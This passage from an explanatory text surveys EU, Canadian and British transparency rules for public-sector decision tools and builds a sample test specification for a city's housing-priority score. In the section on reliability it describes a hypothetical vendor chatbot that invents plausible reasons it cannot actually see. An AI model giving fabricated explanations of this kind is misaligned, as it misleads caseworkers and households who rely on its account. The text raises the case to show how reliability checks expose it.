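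The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of helpful tools that fall outside the list, including software that uses anonymised data to suggest services to people and fill in their applications, and software that only chooses which official will handle a case. The Commission reasons that neither evaluates eligibility. But a family that never receives a suggestion may never apply, so it could lose as much from a faulty suggestion tool as from a faulty score.

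The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's amended text, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy. They must also describe its performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and any features that help explain its output "where applicable". The city's housing department would receive this information, but the households would not.

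*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which the article mentions particularly for tools that give recommendations to a human decision-maker. A provider could arguably satisfy much of this wording with a warning, some training material and an override button, even if caseworkers caught almost no mistakes. Green's criticism of human oversight applies to such a system.

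The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for the deployer. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps an official do so.

### A right to know the tool's part in a decision

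Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a deployer's decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

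A good explanation would tell the household with 64 points that the model ranked it, a caseworker checked the ranking, and its short time without a home kept it below the cut-off. A bad one would say that "an AI system supported our assessment of your needs". The article gives no test for distinguishing a meaningful explanation from an empty one. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

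An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 is unlikely to have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But the GDPR's right is weakest where an official makes a real decision with a tool's help, as is usual in decision support. Article 86 could well matter more to the housing department than the GDPR's right.

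| Duty | Owed to | Does it reach a tool that only advises? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one's own data (GDPR, Article 15) | Affected person | Yes | Already applies |
| Information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Affected person | Only if someone draws strongly on its output | Already applies |
| Instructions and interpretable output (AI Act, Article 13) | Deployer | Yes, if high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
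| Effective human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Officials who oversee the tool | Yes, if high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that the tool is in use (AI Act, Article 26) | Affected person | Yes, if high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of the tool's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Affected person | Yes, if high-risk | 2 August 2026 on paper |

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. A month before, the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on the list. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that check compliance.

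The Act applies later to tools already in service. If a city starts using a high-risk model before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once the model's design changes significantly. If the model is intended for use by public authorities, however, the provider and the city must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that launches its model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years longer to comply than one that launches in January 2028. It is debatable whether retraining a model every year counts as a significant design change, and a city that wants to delay compliance will presumably argue that it doesn't.

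The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, and most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A household that asked for an explanation today might be told that no system is yet high-risk in law. The exemption for older tools also seems to cover Article 86, which would make some households wait until 2030, but this will remain uncertain until a court or regulator rules on it.

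### Tools for choosing a policy

None of these duties clearly applies to the school district's optimiser. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern decisions about individuals, and a timetable applies to everyone at a school. The AI Act's high-risk list includes some uses in education, such as deciding who gets into a school, but not setting school hours. A simulation that estimates which households would lose from a new tax credit would also usually fall outside the list, though it might influence millions of payments.

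Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, as the European Commission explains. If a principal asked a language model for a later start, the system would have to make clear that the answers came from AI and not from a planner. Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. A district that published a chatbot's summary of its new timetable without reading it would have to label the summary as AI-generated. Neither duty would require anyone to tell parents how much weight the optimiser gave to bus costs.

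Treating the two kinds of tool differently makes some sense, because a timetable is public and general laws on consultation may apply to it. But Boston showed that publicity and consultation laws may not be enough. A district that wants its optimiser to be transparent and open to control will mostly have to write those requirements itself.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as those that make them. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires explanations for the people affected and a way to challenge the decision. Because a department has to know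 the level before launch, it must give some thought to explanations before anyone complains. However, the directive deals with decisions about particular people or businesses, so it is poorly suited to tools that compare policies.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires less but applies more widely. Central government bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or interacts directly with the public. The record includes the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. Under that wording, a simulation behind a national tax policy might need a record. But the standard is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and a published record does not entitle a household to an explanation of its own case.

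### Levels of transparency

The EU provides no scale for "meaningful" or "sufficiently transparent". The engineering standard IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table uses the housing tool to illustrate the end-user levels, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

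| Level | What an end user can get | What the caseworker would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A score of 64 |
| 1 | General information on how the system works | A leaflet on the four features |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A guide she can search |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about one case | The points that make up the 64 |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | The new total, 72, if she adds a hospital visit |
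| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | The source of each hospital record while she is checking visits |

A city can write a required level into a contract. If the contract requires level 4 and the screen cannot recalculate a score, the tool fails the requirement. The city still has to decide which level each group needs. The highest is not always the best, since a caseworker with 40 files to clear may not want continuous explanation.

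The standard's groups suit robots better than housing lists. A household on a housing list doesn't use the tool, so it is not an end user. It is closer to a bystander, but one of the duties to bystanders is to warn them that sensors are collecting information. That warning does little to help a family with a wrong entry in its file. A city that adopted the standard unchanged would set no level for the people most affected, so it should add a group for them.

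### A check on reliability

The levels also don't measure whether an explanation is true. Suppose two vendors bid for the housing contract. The first offers the points table, which reaches level 4 because its screen answers "why?" and "what if?". The second offers an opaque model with a chatbot that appears to reach level 5 because it answers any question at length and adapts to the caseworker. But the chatbot has no access to the model's calculation and makes up its reasons from the file.

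Winikoff and colleagues designed a scoresheet that would show the difference. It records whether the reliability of explanations is "low" or "high" and what steps the vendor took to make them reliable. Explanations taken directly from the model or from a log of what it did can rate high. If a separate model produces them, the vendor has to show that they match the real reasons, for example by changing those reasons in a test case and checking that the output changes too. The first bid would rate high and the second low.

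The rest of the sheet covers what a tool can explain. It records whether the buyer has information on how the system works and how well, whether the buyer can speak to the developers and to trusted experts in the field, and whether explanations include a level of confidence. It also lists the questions the tool can answer, including the less familiar "how to still be this?", meaning what could change without altering the result. For example, a household offered a sofa to sleep on for two weeks might want to know whether it would lose its place on the list by accepting.

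The researchers wrote the sheet because earlier tools were too vague. A European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, for instance, has only two questions on explanations, and one is whether the developer explained the decisions to users. The researchers applied their sheet to a range of systems to show that people could fill it in. This is evidence that the sheet is usable, but not that buyers who use it choose better tools. The sheet gives no total score, so before opening the bids, a city has to decide which answers would rule out a vendor.

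### Explanations that lead to an action

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, focuses on the person receiving the explanation and distinguishes six types. For the housing list, a rationale explanation would cover why the household scored 64, and a data explanation would cover which entries the city used. A responsibility explanation would name the people who run the model and the team that reviews decisions. The other three types cover fairness, safety and performance, and the tool's impact on people and society.

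Each of the ICO's six types of explanation covers both process, meaning how the city designed and ran the tool, and outcome, meaning a single decision. For fairness, the process explanation might cover how the city tested for gaps between groups, and the outcome explanation covers whether similar households got similar treatment. When a person makes the final decision, the ICO also wants the organisation to explain how and why that person reached it with the tool's help. Parliament changed data protection law in 2025, so some legal details in the guidance may be out of date, but the six types do not depend on them.

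Responsibility is the type of explanation that engineers are most likely to forget, since no explanation method produces it. It includes how to ask for a review, how long the review takes and what the reviewer will consider, which could be more useful to a household than a chart of SHAP values.

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. Looking at mock-up screens, the doctors imagined choosing a drug dose, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. From the interviews, the researchers built a catalogue linking 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions take place in the software, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The rest are changes in the user's thinking,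 and one doctor could name no action except that "I would trust the application more."

A designer can use the catalogue to predict which action each piece of information should lead to, then test the prediction by watching whether users take that action. However, the participants described what they would do with a non-interactive screen, and people often act differently at work. All 14 were users of the imagined tool, and no patients or students took part, so the catalogue may leave out actions that matter to affected people, such as appealing a decision.

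Requirements should give less weight to changes in users' attitudes than the catalogue might suggest, because higher trust does not necessarily mean better decisions. It is safer to require something an observer can see, such as a corrected entry.

### A specification for the housing score

The table below lists requirements for the invented city's points table, covering the audiences that a stakeholder-first method would identify. The thresholds are illustrative. No law or standard sets them, and another city might reasonably choose others.

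| Role | Information owed | Action it must permit | Test before launch | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Its four entries with their sources and dates, its score, the cut-off, and how to ask for a review | Correct an entry or ask for a review | 30 people who have been homeless each read a sample letter with one wrong entry | 24 find the error and report it within 20 minutes |
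| Caseworker | The points for each feature, the source of each entry, and the tool's known weaknesses | Override a wrong score and record the reason | Each caseworker judges 100 old files, 20 of them with wrong scores | On average, they catch at least 12 wrong scores and reject at most 8 right ones |
| Reviewer | The stored entries, cut-off and version of the table | Recalculate a score and change the result | The reviewer rebuilds 50 past scores and handles 10 mock appeals | All 50 scores match, and each successful appeal restores a place within ten days |
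| Auditor | All the records, the log of overrides, and permission to run the model | Measure errors by group and report them to the council | The auditor recalculates the city's error rates without its help | Every rate is within one percentage point |
| Council and voters | Two pages on the purpose, the features, the error rates and the number of overrides | Change the rule or end its use | 20 residents and councillors read the pages and explain what the score measures | 16 explain it correctly, and the council votes on renewal every year |

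The caseworkers' threshold is 80 correct decisions on the 100 files, the number they would get right by accepting every score. If they catch 12 of the 20 wrong scores and accept 72 of the 80 right ones, they get 84 right. If they got fewer than 80 right, the city would do better without their corrections, at least on files like these.

The households' threshold is imprecise. If exactly 24 of 30 people pass, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. Testing 200 people would narrow that range, but it would cost more and take longer. Participants also know they are being tested, so they may check the letter more carefully than a family that opens the real one on a bad day. The city should therefore examine a random sample of files after launch. If the sample suggests that 40 households have a wrong entry but only six have reported one, the letter is not working,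 even if it passed the trial.

With an opaque model, the city would also need to require that the reasons given in the letters be accurate. For each of 200 letters, a tester could change the fact given as the main reason and run the model again. The city might reject the tool if the score failed to change as expected for more than two letters. The points table passes this test as long as the software copies the right rows into the letter.

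The contract also has to state what happens if the tool fails a test. If the city pays the vendor in full whatever the results, the tests are not binding. The city could hold back a fifth of the price until the tool passes and require the vendor to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the letter.

### Two requirements in conflict

The reviewer's row requires the city to keep the entries behind every score. But under data protection law, an organisation should not keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The entries include records of hospital visits and disabilities, which many families would like the city to delete as soon as possible.

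Keeping the records for six months, the AI Act's minimum for automatic logs, would be too short for the auditor. The score predicts a year ahead, so nobody can compare it with what happened until 12 months have passed. If the city kept everything for five years, the auditor could compare several versions of the table, but a leak could expose around 5,000 households instead of 1,500.

No explanation method or legal text settles how long is right. The designer can set out the options, but someone with authority over the housing list has to choose. The record of that choice might look like this.

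| Item | Entry in the city's log |
|---|---|
| Requirements in conflict | Reviewers and auditors can rebuild any score; the city deletes health data promptly |
| Options | Delete entries 6 months, 18 months or 5 years after each score |
| Choice | 18 months, which leaves six months to check each prediction |
| Who bears the cost | Households, whose health data stay on file for a year longer than the six-month minimum |
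| Protection | After six months only the reviewer and auditor can open the entries, and the system logs each visit |
| Decided by | Head of housing, after hearing the auditor, the data protection officer and a tenants' group |
| Objection | The tenants' group wanted 13 months |
| Test | In month 19 the auditor searches for 20 expired files and finds none |
| Reason to reopen | The auditor finishes the check within a month, two years running |

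The tenants' group lost this argument, but it knows the argument would reopen if the auditor turned out to need only a month. There would then be no case for 18 months, and the group's 13 months would be enough.
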